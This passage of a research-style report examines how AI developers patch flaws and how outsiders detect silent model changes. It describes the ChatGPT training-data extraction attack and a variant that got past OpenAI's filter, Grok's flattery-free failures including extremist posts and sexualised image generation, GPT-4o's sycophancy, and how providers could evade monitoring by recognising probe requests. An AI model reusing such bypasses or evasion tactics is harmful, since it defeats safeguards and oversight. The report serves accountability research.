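| Retraining | The model's usual behaviour | Possibly the knowledge or ability beneath that behaviour | Different answers, but not the reason for them |
| Rolling back or withdrawing | Whatever the faulty version introduced | Any flaw that the earlier version already had | That the behaviour has stopped, with no faulty version left to test |

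Retraining is especially hard to identify from outside. Providers may modify a model in response to new jailbreaks, and outsiders mostly do not monitor such changes, according to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They propose a cheap test that can detect very small changes but does not identify their cause. A retrained model, an edited system prompt and new processors can all trigger it.

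A silent patch leaves no public record of the flaw or the change, while a narrow patch stops the reported examples but leaves the wider flaw in place. A patch can be one without being the other, though people often confuse the two. Microsoft's 2022 repair of Azure Synapse was silent at first, yet Tenable found the flaw gone from every region it tested. In January 2026, X publicly announced a patch to the image tools of its chatbot Grok that left most of the flaw in place. A patch that is both silent and narrow is the most harmful, because people remain exposed and nobody has a reason to look for what is left.

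### The memorised text in ChatGPT

The best-documented narrow patch followed the 2023 discovery that ChatGPT could reproduce private text from its training data. According to *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, Milad Nasr of Google DeepMind was working on another paper on 11 July when he noticed that ChatGPT responded very strangely to one odd type of request. On 31 July he and his colleagues found that long passages of the output matched a public collection of training text. They sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published 90 days later, on 28 November.

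In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) merged several public datasets into nine terabytes of text and searched it for ChatGPT's output, to prove that the model was copying text rather than inventing it. They looked for exact matches of at least 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a row. They had found that news articles written after the largest dataset was compiled shared at most 25 tokens in a row with it, apart from direct quotations, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

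Researchers recovered more than ten thousand passages of ChatGPT's training data with about $200 of queries, and they estimated that more queries would yield over ten times as much. In their most productive set-up, more than five per cent of ChatGPT's output was copied from its training data. One answer contained a real email address and phone number.

When the paper came out, reporters tried the method and ChatGPT refused the request, according to 404 Media's *Google researchers' attack convinces ChatGPT to reveal its training data*. So by the time readers heard about the main finding, they could not reproduce it on the live service. They could still rerun the paper's experiments on open-weight models and confirm that the published passages existed elsewhere on the internet. Those matches make it very unlikely that the model invented the text, but readers had to trust the researchers that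 the passages came from ChatGPT.

The researchers explain why such a patch would not be enough by distinguishing a vulnerability, a weakness in a system, from an exploit, an attack that takes advantage of it. Here the exploit was the odd request. The vulnerability was that ChatGPT had memorised a significant part of its training data and could be pushed out of its normal way of chatting. OpenAI could train the model to refuse the request, or filter it out, without removing any memorised text. The researchers compare this to a firewall that drops every message containing a certain database command, which stops the known attack but leaves the program behind the firewall open to others.

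Events soon proved them right. In January 2024 engineers at Dropbox, which uses OpenAI's models in its products, found that the new filter caught only the form of request that the paper had emphasised. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) reports that a slight variation still extracted memorised text from GPT-3.5, the model in the original study, and from the newer GPT-4. Dropbox told OpenAI on 24 January and saw on 29 January that the filter caught more forms of the request. OpenAI had asked Dropbox to wait 90 days before publishing but agreed to let it publish on 19 March, after 55 days.

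Training the model to behave well does not solve the problem either, because it changes what the model usually does with memorised text without removing the text. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, describes two attacks that undo this training and recover thousands of memorised passages from commercial models, including ChatGPT.

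The case somewhat supports giving advance notice. OpenAI had a block in place by about the time of publication, so readers could not simply copy the method from the paper and collect strangers' contact details. But the 90-day embargo kept less secret than it seemed to, because several other people had independently found the same trick in early August 2023, before OpenAI received the draft. Like Nasr at first, they did not realise that the strange output was training data, so the embargo mainly hid that fact.

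The date of the patch is also unclear. Breitenbach and Wood place the first filter after the paper's publication in one passage, but in another they describe OpenAI as already filtering when the paper came out. Even Dropbox's engineers left the date uncertain, though the company tested the service regularly and had a commercial reason to watch it.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI handled a flaw in GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, very differently. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. OpenAI monitored the results for two days. Late on Sunday 27 April it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a rollback that took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives this timeline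 and explains the cause.

During training, a model receives a score for each answer and becomes more likely to give answers that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so according to OpenAI's early assessment, the new score weakened the main one, which had kept flattery in check. Several other changes that had looked good separately may have added to the effect. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because a small group of trial users liked it.

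The prompt edit was a stopgap, since new instructions could restrain the flattery but not undo what the model had learned from the scores. The rollback removed the whole update, so this patch was neither narrow nor silent. Outsiders could have noticed the flattery, but they could hardly have worked out that a feedback button had contributed to it.

OpenAI's explanation gives no figures on how often the model flattered users before the update, during it or after the rollback, and OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery at the time. The older version, whose answers OpenAI calls "more balanced", may well have flattered users too, only less. Users could no longer compare the two versions in ChatGPT.

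OpenAI also admits that it did not announce the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little information. It therefore publicized the fix more than the update that introduced the flaw. If a researcher had noticed the flattery on Saturday 26 April and given OpenAI the customary 90 days before publishing, the researcher would have been unable to demonstrate the flaw by Tuesday or so, and would not have warned users while it was present. OpenAI repaired the flaw in less than a week without an outsider's embargo.

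### Edits to Grok's instructions

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into his social network, X. In 2025 xAI repaired it several times by editing the system prompt, often in public view. xAI let users see the prompt, and in February they noticed a new instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed the change on a former OpenAI employee and said the company had reverted it as soon as people pointed it out.

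Removing the instruction did not restore the old answers. In tests that April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that xAI may also have retrained the model or adjusted the probabilities of its answers, but this is a guess that readers could not confirm or rule out from the published prompt.

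On 14 May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog. xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to Grok's system prompt, restored the earlier version and promised to publish all its system prompts on GitHub. The Decoder reported that X also appeared to have deleted many of the replies. xAI had admitted the flaw, but anyone who wanted to count or classify the replies afterwards had to rely on other people's copies.

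The worst episode began late on 7 July, when an update gave Grok outdated instructions. For 16 hours it was susceptible to extremist posts on X, and it praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies. xAI then paused the bot. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI's engineers experimented with the instructions to find which ones had caused the behaviour, and that the company published three of them with an apology. Few developers have published this much detail about the cause of a failure.

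A week later xAI edited the prompt of its new model, Grok 4, which had been searching for Musk's opinions when users asked for its own. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) found the change on GitHub. One added line required answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. No earlier instruction had told the model to look up Musk's views, so the behavior probably came from training and could return if a future prompt omits the new line.

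Repairs to a prompt can also fail to carry over to the next model. After the antisemitic posts, xAI edited Grok 3's prompt to remove a permission to make "politically incorrect" statements, but Grok 4's prompt included the same permission, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*.

Outsiders can use published system prompts to test how a developer's edits changed a model's answers. The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions through its API, using the system prompts that xAI had published at different times. It found that xAI had repeatedly pushed the answers to the right, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. This method only approximates an old version, because xAI may have changed the model itself since, but outsiders can rarely get even this close to a version that a provider has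 replaced.

The method depends on a complete archive, and xAI's was incomplete. Willison noticed that one of the three instructions xAI blamed in July did not appear anywhere in it, so a researcher who checked the archive on 8 July would have missed that cause. xAI was updating the archive by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live.

Most other developers published no system prompts for outsiders to check. In November 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed none for their leading models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). Anthropic published the prompts for its apps and promised to log changes, but this did not cover its API. OpenAI later explained the edit it made to ChatGPT's prompt on that Sunday night in April, but left out the wording.

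### Grok's image restrictions and the retests

In the first weeks of 2026, people used Grok to undress women and some children in photographs. On 9 January, X limited Grok's image tools on its network to paying subscribers. The separate Grok app remained open to everyone, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, told Fortune (2026) that the step placed no meaningful limit on the model itself. It reduced the number of people who could use the flaw but did not repair it.

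X announced stronger measures on 14 January, as Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, reported. It would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, and would block such images in places where they are illegal. Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed. They asked it to show the subjects in sexually provocative or humiliating poses and often added that the person had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* carries the results:

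- From 14 to 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests, or 82 per cent. In 31 of those cases the reporters had warned it that the subject was vulnerable.
- On 27 and 28 January, it did so for 29 of 43 requests, or 67 per cent.

ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests.

The second round came five days after Reuters first asked the companies for comment, so it also tested how they responded to the warning. The rate fell, but there were so few requests that the drop could be due to chance, which is why repairs need proper statistical tests. X and xAI did not answer when Reuters asked whether they had changed anything between the two rounds. Their internal records might show whether they did, and the European Commission has ordered X to keep those that concern Grok.

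Even the failures were hard to interpret. Grok called a request inappropriate in only seven cases. At other times it did not respond, gave a generic error or drew a different person. A tester who receives an error message can't tell whether a safeguard worked or the service broke down.

Other tests found further gaps in the patch. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reports that Grok readily put a reporter in bikinis and fetish gear for free, and that the website didn't even require an account. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* reports that American users could still make images of real people in revealing clothing in the Grok app. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that a think tank found nudity or sexual activity in an overwhelming majority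 of a mid-January sample of Grok users' content. This finding is weaker evidence against the patch, because sexual content doesn't necessarily depict a real person.

After the announced change, Reuters found that Grok's public account on X no longer produced the same flood of images. X had restricted Grok where everyone could see the problem, but the chatbot could still do much of what it had done before. Without the retests, the public could have judged the fix only by X's announcement and a cleaner feed, which both suggested a more complete repair than the reporters found.

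In June 2026 WIRED found sexualised deepfakes of famous women still hosted on Grok's website. The companies did not answer its questions, but the images soon disappeared, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. This was the right result for the women pictured, and a researcher's wish to check the story could not justify leaving the images online. But it also shows how quickly a request for comment can lead to the removal of the evidence behind a finding.

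### The case for patching quietly

Developers have a reasonable argument for changing a model first and saying little about it:

1. Users are at risk until the developer acts.
2. Preparing a public notice takes time.
3. Attackers can use a detailed notice to get around the patch.

Therefore the developer should patch at once and keep the details to itself.

Delaying a patch can prolong harm to users. Another day's delay in fixing GPT-4o would have meant another day of bad advice for people who relied on it in a personal crisis. It would also have been wrong for xAI to leave Grok running on 8 July so that researchers could collect a better sample.

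The second point is also true, but it justifies only a short silence, because a developer can disclose the flaw after fixing it. OpenAI published its long explanation on 2 May, four days after it began the rollback, and had shared some details earlier that week. xAI published its account of the July failure three days after pausing the bot.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the flaw. Attackers gain little from learning that a feedback button made a chatbot flatter people. But a notice describing exactly which requests ChatGPT's filter refused would have pointed them towards the variation that Dropbox later found. Disclosure is most dangerous when the patch is narrow, because attackers can do little with a notice about a complete repair. So developers have the best reason for secrecy when users most need to know that part of the flaw remains.

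A developer can deal with much of this by leaving out the technical details. It can publish the date of the change, the versions affected, the type of harm and which of the five responses it chose, and keep the filter's rules private until it has a more general repair. Microsoft and Google already publish notices of critical cloud flaws.

If developers object that they change their models too often to report everything, they could limit their notices to changes that respond to a report of harm, which are far fewer. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, each combining many smaller adjustments, yet it has promised to go further and announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT. In 2023, one dated line saying that ChatGPT now refused certain requests because of a privacy flaw would have shown when the first filter appeared. It would not have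 revealed the refusals to attackers, who could already see them.

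## Version pinning and the detection of unannounced changes

When a developer changes a model without announcing it, outsiders can protect themselves by using a version that the provider has promised not to alter, or by testing the model regularly for differences. Providers' promises cover less than many users assume, and a test can detect a change without showing what it was.

### Snapshots and aliases

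Software that uses a hosted model sends the model's name with each request. Some names refer to a snapshot, a version the provider says will not change. Others are aliases, which the provider can point to a different snapshot at any time. Two researchers who report testing "gpt-4o" may therefore have tested different snapshots.

Anthropic used to put a date in the name of every snapshot, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. The same name without the date was an alias. According to a 2025 version of Anthropic's *Models overview*, the company typically moved each alias to the newest snapshot within a week of its release and advised customers to use the dated names in finished products. Anthropic dropped the dates with the Claude 4.6 generation. According to its *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot, and an updated version would get a new name. Anthropic calls it a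 common misconception that such names point to the latest version. The mistake is easy to make because claude-sonnet-4-5 has the same format but is an alias.

OpenAI's undated model name gpt-4o was an alias for a dated snapshot. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked when gpt-4o had started pointing to the snapshot of 6 August 2024. The reply was a table of where each alias pointed at the time, with no dates for the switches. If the finder of a flaw recorded only the alias and the day of the test, nobody can work out which snapshot gave the answers without those dates.

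OpenAI also updates some models without renaming them. On 28 May 2026, it announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API, so a finding about "GPT-5.5 Instant" now needs a date as well as a name.

Consumer apps don't offer pinning. A ChatGPT user can choose a model but not last month's version of it. Yet many of the best-known flaws, including GPT-4o's flattery and the behaviour that followed edits to Grok's system prompt, appeared in consumer products. Pinning mostly helps researchers who test through an API, and their results may not match what the public sees in the app.

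### What can change behind a pinned name

Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration of a named model. The promise doesn't cover what the company calls the serving infrastructure, which includes the router that directs requests, the safety classifiers and the software that picks each word of the answer. Anthropic tells customers that if a pinned model starts to behave differently, the most likely cause is an infrastructure update.

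Claude Fable 5 shows how much this exception can cover. Anthropic still lists claude-fable-5 as an active model, but a researcher who pins it today gets the June 2026 weights behind the classifier that Anthropic added after Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8 answers some requests instead. The snapshot hasn't changed by Anthropic's definition, but Amazon's jailbreak no longer works on it.

When Anthropic released Fable, it announced that a classifier would detect when someone was using the model to develop advanced language models, which Anthropic's terms forbade, and would then make the answers worse without telling the user. According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, the possible methods included rewriting the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it worked, and applying a small set of extra trained weights. After public protest, Anthropic dropped the secrecy,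 and Fable now visibly redirects such requests to Opus 4.8.

Under the original plan, two people using the same model name could have received answers of different quality, and neither would have seen an error message. Forethought warns that a provider could use the same methods to change answers for one political group or even one person, and could switch the change on and off quickly, though it doesn't report that this has happened. Even an honest promise about weights therefore doesn't guarantee that everyone gets the same model.

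Server faults can have a similar effect. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse in 2025 and went undetected for weeks. At their peak, the bugs affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A researcher testing the model then could have reported a flaw that came from the servers rather than the model itself.

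The same model can also answer the same question differently, because a language model gives every possible next token a probability and then usually draws one at random. The probabilities also vary slightly, because providers process many customers' requests together, which affects the arithmetic, and may send successive requests to different chips. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, the probabilities it returned fluctuated around a stable average. One changed answer is therefore poor evidence of a changed model, and any serious test has to compare averages.

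### Retired models

A snapshot is available only until the provider retires it. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and any request to the model fails once it is retired. OpenAI gave six months' notice that it will remove six snapshots from its API on 11 December 2026, according to Private DevOps.

| Snapshot | Date of notice | Date of removal | Days of notice | Age at removal |
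|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 61 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 | Almost 15 months |
| GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 | 16 months |
| OpenAI o3 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 | Almost 20 months |

Sixty days' notice of a model's retirement is shorter than the customary 90-day embargo. Suppose a researcher had told Anthropic about a flaw in Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 November 2026, the day before the company announced the model's retirement. After a 90-day embargo, the researcher would publish on 20 February 2027, 29 days after the model's removal. Even under Transluce's 60-day limit, readers would have only one day to check the finding.

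Finders can reduce this risk by checking when the model is due to be retired before they agree to an embargo. Anthropic lists the earliest possible retirement date of each active model, which for Claude Fable 5.2 is 9 November 2027. OpenAI's API can return a shutdown date for a model that has one. A retired model may also remain available on another company's platform, because Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure and part of Google Cloud have their own retirement schedules, but that platform's filters and servers may affect the model's answers.

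Aliases can make a retirement easy to miss. In *Clarification needed*, another thread on the forum, a developer asked whether the alias gpt-5-mini would still work after its snapshot shut down, and which model it would then point to. For research, an alias that redirects to a different model is worse than one that fails, because the researcher gets a plausible answer instead of an error showing that the original model has gone.

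OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in stages. C# Corner's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and Older Models* (2026) says the model would be retired on 13 February 2026, including from the API, but Aigazine reports that the change affected only ChatGPT. OpenAI had separately told developers that on 17 February it would remove chatgpt-4o-latest, the API's name for the ChatGPT version, which never had a dated snapshot. So researchers could still query the dated GPT-4o models built for developers after most of the public had lost access to the ChatGPT version. Neither ChatGPT nor the API still offered the flattering update of April 2025, which OpenAI had withdrawn within days.

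There was a reasonable case for retiring GPT-4o. A critic quoted by VentureBeat thought its training had made it especially prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions, and he saw the users' campaign to save it as a sign of how strongly it had influenced them. If he was right, users were better off without the model, but researchers had particular reason to keep studying it. A provider could close a model to the public and still leave it open to researchers.

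Most researchers cannot use a hosted model after its developer retires it. In 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its retired models, and its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the first full retirement under the new process, on 5 January 2026. Researchers could therefore re-examine a disputed finding years later, but those outside Anthropic would need its permission. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for ongoing and comparative studies, and hopes "at some point" to make past models public again. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, and refers them to its sales team.

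Even with full access to a model's old weights, researchers might not be able to reproduce an old failure. If the flaw depended on a system prompt or a gap in a filter, the provider would also have to restore the old prompt or filter.

### How log-probability tracking works

Early attempts to measure changes compared scores on sets of questions. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) did this for versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI had openly named as different. Its results show that a new version can behave differently from its predecessor, but not that OpenAI altered a pinned version. The approach also takes thousands of queries. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day in 2025 but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

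Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper way, which uses the probabilities behind an answer and ignores the answer itself. Some APIs return the likeliest candidates for each token with their log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of their probabilities. A token that is certain has a log-probability of 0, one with a 50 per cent chance has about −0.7, and one with a 1 per cent chance has about −4.6. The method has five steps:

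1. Send the model the letter "x" and ask for a single token in reply, along with the log-probabilities of the top candidates.
2. Repeat the request several times, and later collect a second set of replies in the same way. The laboratory tests used ten replies in each set.
3. Average each token's log-probability within each set. If a token is missing from one reply's list, use the lowest value on that list, since the true value can't be higher.
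4. For each token, take the difference between its two averages and ignore the sign. The mean of these differences is the distance between the sets, S.
5. Check whether chance could explain a distance that large.

In symbols, if there are n tokens and token i has the average a(i) in the first set and b(i) in the second:

S = (|a(1) − b(1)| + |a(2) − b(2)| + … + |a(n) − b(n)|) / n

Suppose three tokens average −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 on Monday and −0.5, −1.5 and −2.4 on Tuesday. The differences are 0, 0.3 and 0.6, so S is 0.3.

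The last step is a permutation test. If the model hasn't changed, it makes no difference which replies came on Monday and which on Tuesday. So the tester divides all twenty replies at random into two groups of ten, recalculates S, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of random divisions that give a distance at least as large as the original one. If only 3 divisions in 1,000 reach 0.3, the p-value is 0.003 and the model has very probably changed. The test needs no assumptions about how log-probabilities randomly vary, which suits a system whose inner workings the tester can't see.

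### Accuracy and cost

To find out how small a change their method can detect, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models. They trained some versions further, by as little as a single step on one example, added random noise to others, and deleted some of the weights in the rest. They then compared their method with two others. Model Equality Testing compares the wording of answers to 25 prompts, and the second method compares how often a model answers each of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions correctly.

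Each method received a score, called the AUC, for how well it separates changed models from unchanged ones. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The new method is only slightly more accurate overall than the algebra questions, and the margins of error overlap, but it costs far less, assuming GPT-4.1's prices. It could also reliably detect when about one weight in a thousand was missing, whereas the algebra questions could do so only when one in sixteen was missing, and Model Equality Testing only when half were.

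All three methods performed poorly on changes made with LoRA, a lightweight form of training that adds a small set of adjustable weights and leaves the original ones alone. In one test model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary training step. Developers might well use LoRA to correct one narrow behaviour, so some repairs may be among the hardest changes to detect. The test models also had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading hosted models.

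### Monitoring 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then used the method on live services. They monitored 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider) from ten providers, sending a request every hour for more than four months. Neither Anthropic nor Google was among the ten.

The permutation test alone would have been impractical because, at the usual threshold of 5 per cent, an hourly test raises about 438 false alarms a year on a model that never changes. The researchers instead compared each day's replies with the next day's and raised an alarm only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities typically grew or shrank by a factor of about 2.7. The live monitoring was therefore much less sensitive than the laboratory tests and would have missed many small changes that the method can detect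 in principle.

Even so, it found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Taken together, the endpoints had been under observation for 42.8 years, so the average endpoint changed 0.86 times a year. Providers differed widely:

| Provider | Endpoints | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
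| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The lack of alarms on OpenAI's 19 endpoints is unlikely to be luck. They were monitored for a combined 6.9 years, which at the average rate would have produced about six alarms. The chance of seeing none would then be less than three in a thousand. This is evidence against a complaint in *Model comparison pages*, a forum thread in which a developer accused OpenAI of breaking customers' applications for almost two years with "stealth changes" to versioned models. It doesn't refute the complaint, because the monitoring covered only part of 2025 and would have missed small changes and new filters. The same method flagged a change in GPT-4o as served by Microsoft's Azure, so a model's stability can depend on who hosts it.

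Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were in open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model and keep an exact copy, but many people use one through a hosting company, which can compress the weights to save money or change the software that runs them. A flaw found through a host may therefore not appear in the downloaded file. Running the same test on the file shows whether it does. If the flaw appears only in the hosted version, the finder should report it to the host.

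In June and July 2025 the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. No provider confirmed or explained a particular change. Customers who ask about an alarm on their own endpoint can probably expect similar responses.

### Testing without log-probabilities

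Log-probability tracking works only where the provider returns log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues could reach 710 endpoints through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and 164 of them (23 per cent) returned log-probabilities. Providers can also restrict the requests used for tracking. In September 2025 OpenAI began to refuse OpenRouter requests for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models, though its own API still accepted them. The reason is unknown. The test would still work with longer replies, but it would cost more.

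Most of the same team published a method in February 2026 that needs only the model's answers. It relies on the temperature setting, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. A model gives each candidate token a score z, and at temperature T the token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T). As T approaches zero, the model always chooses the token with the highest score, unless several tokens tie for it, in which case it chooses among the tied tokens at random. The researchers call a prompt that produces such a tie a border input.

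Border inputs react strongly to tiny changes. Suppose that two tokens have equal scores, and an update then raises one of them by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50 per cent to 50.25 per cent, which would take a huge number of requests to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 50 per cent to 99.995 per cent, and a handful of requests will show that the model now almost always returns the same token. The paper proves the general result that, as the temperature falls towards zero, a small change becomes almost undetectable with an ordinary prompt, while with a border input the signal grows without limit for nearly any change to the weights.

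The tester finds border inputs by sending random prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeping those that get more than one answer. On most of the commercial services tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. The tester records the answers each border input produces, then sends it again later to check whether the answers have changed. According to Chauvin and colleagues, who tried the method on 131 endpoints from 34 providers, it is about as accurate as log-probability tracking and costs a thirtieth as much as the next-best method that uses only answers.

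Anthropic has since removed the temperature setting, which the method depends on. The version of its API dated 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets a temperature, and earlier versions reject anything but the default for Claude 4.7 and later models. Anthropic says the setting no longer applies to current models, and nothing suggests that it wanted to prevent monitoring. But outsiders can no longer run the border-input test on those models in its original form. They can still compare many ordinary answers, as Model Equality Testing does, but this costs more and misses smaller changes.

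### What an alarm can and cannot show

An alarm means that the model's answers, or the probabilities behind them, have shifted, but it doesn't identify the cause. In one alarm at the hosting company Chutes, the tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, so the cause was probably a superficial change in how the company's software converted tokens to text. Chauvin and colleagues think providers should disclose any change that affects answers, whatever its cause, because any such change can spoil an experiment. But the cause matters a great deal to someone trying to prove that a developer patched a reported flaw.

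The timing of an alarm can help show whether a researcher's report of a flaw prompted the change. If changes come at random at the average rate of 0.86 a year, the chance that an unrelated one falls in the week after the report is under 2 per cent. Over a 90-day embargo, the chance rises to about 19 per cent, or over 40 per cent at a provider that changes its models as often as Fireworks. An early alarm therefore suggests that the report prompted the change, but a later one is weak evidence unless the flaw disappeared at the same time. Even then, the developer may have planned the update before the report arrived.

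A test that finds no change is just as hard to interpret. A new filter that blocks requests about weapons should not affect the reply to the letter "x", and neither should a block on the exact examples in a finder's report. Yet these are the quickest repairs a developer can make. Chauvin and colleagues argue that most realistic changes to a model affect the first token of its reply. That is plausible for changes to the weights or the system prompt, but not for software that checks requests before they reach the model. Testing with harmless questions would also have missed Anthropic's original plan for Fable, because the plan applied only to people building language models.

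A provider could avoid detection by recognising the monitoring requests and always answering them with the old model. An hourly one-letter request would be easy to spot. Chauvin and colleagues reply that this could create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that getting caught would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. Testers can make evasion harder by varying their prompts, and the researchers found that the choice of prompt makes little difference to accuracy.

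Monitoring is most useful as a trigger for further tests. A year of hourly checks costs cents, so a finder can start them before reporting a flaw and rerun the full set of test cases whenever a check raises an alarm. The finder should also rerun those cases on a fixed schedule to catch the filters that the checks will miss.

### Proving which model answered

Every method so far draws conclusions from a model's behaviour. In provable inference, the provider instead supplies mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular answer. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve, which it built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives two reasons why users need such proof. A service that passes requests between providers may secretly substitute a cheaper model, and an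 attacker may tamper with answers before they reach the user.

In FlashProve, the provider first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, which commits it to those exact weights. For each answer, the provider then produces a proof that the committed weights generated that answer, and the user's computer checks the proof against the fingerprint. The proof is zero-knowledge, meaning it shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it, so the provider can keep its weights private.

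Anthropic tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main figures:

- Preparing the fingerprint takes about 39 minutes per model and then serves for roughly 16 million requests.
- One high-end Nvidia chip produces proofs at about 110 tokens a second, so a request of 1,024 tokens takes about nine seconds.
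- Each such proof takes up about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds.

*Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only previous proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve is thousands of times faster, but it still uses 70 to 95 times as much computing time as running the model. Because of this overhead, a provider is unlikely to prove every answer it gives customers. It could more easily prove the few thousand answers that an evaluator collects, or a random sample. The provider must not know in advance which answers it will have to prove, or it could use the committed model only for those.

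The prototype's reliability is not yet fully established. Anthropic wrote the prototype's main security guarantees in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical proofs. But the technical paper, the Lean version and the working code are separate, and Pogorelec reports that the team won't promise that they match. People have to compare them by hand.

Some approaches take fewer resources but require something to compare against. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues check a provider's answers against the predictions of a trusted copy of the same model, allowing for the harmless numerical noise that makes two runs of an unchanged model differ. This works well for open-weight models, but an outsider has no trusted copy of a private one. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes another option, confidential computing, which uses security features already built into modern processors and some AI chips.

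A FlashProve proof would show whether a provider had changed the weights behind a pinned name. It could still be checked after the model was retired, because the check needs neither the weights nor the running service. But the fingerprint identifies only the weights, not the system prompt the provider added or a classifier that refuses requests before they reach the model. Anthropic could have provided a proof for every answer from Fable 5's weights in June and July 2026 without revealing that it had put a new filter in front of them. *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that there are no plans to deploy the system at Anthropic or any other laboratory.

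## Recording a flaw and testing the repair

Providers do not yet prove which model gave an answer, so a finder who wants the developer to be the first to know has to collect the evidence before sending the report. The finder should also leave some test cases out of the report and use them to check the repair later.

### What to save before giving notice

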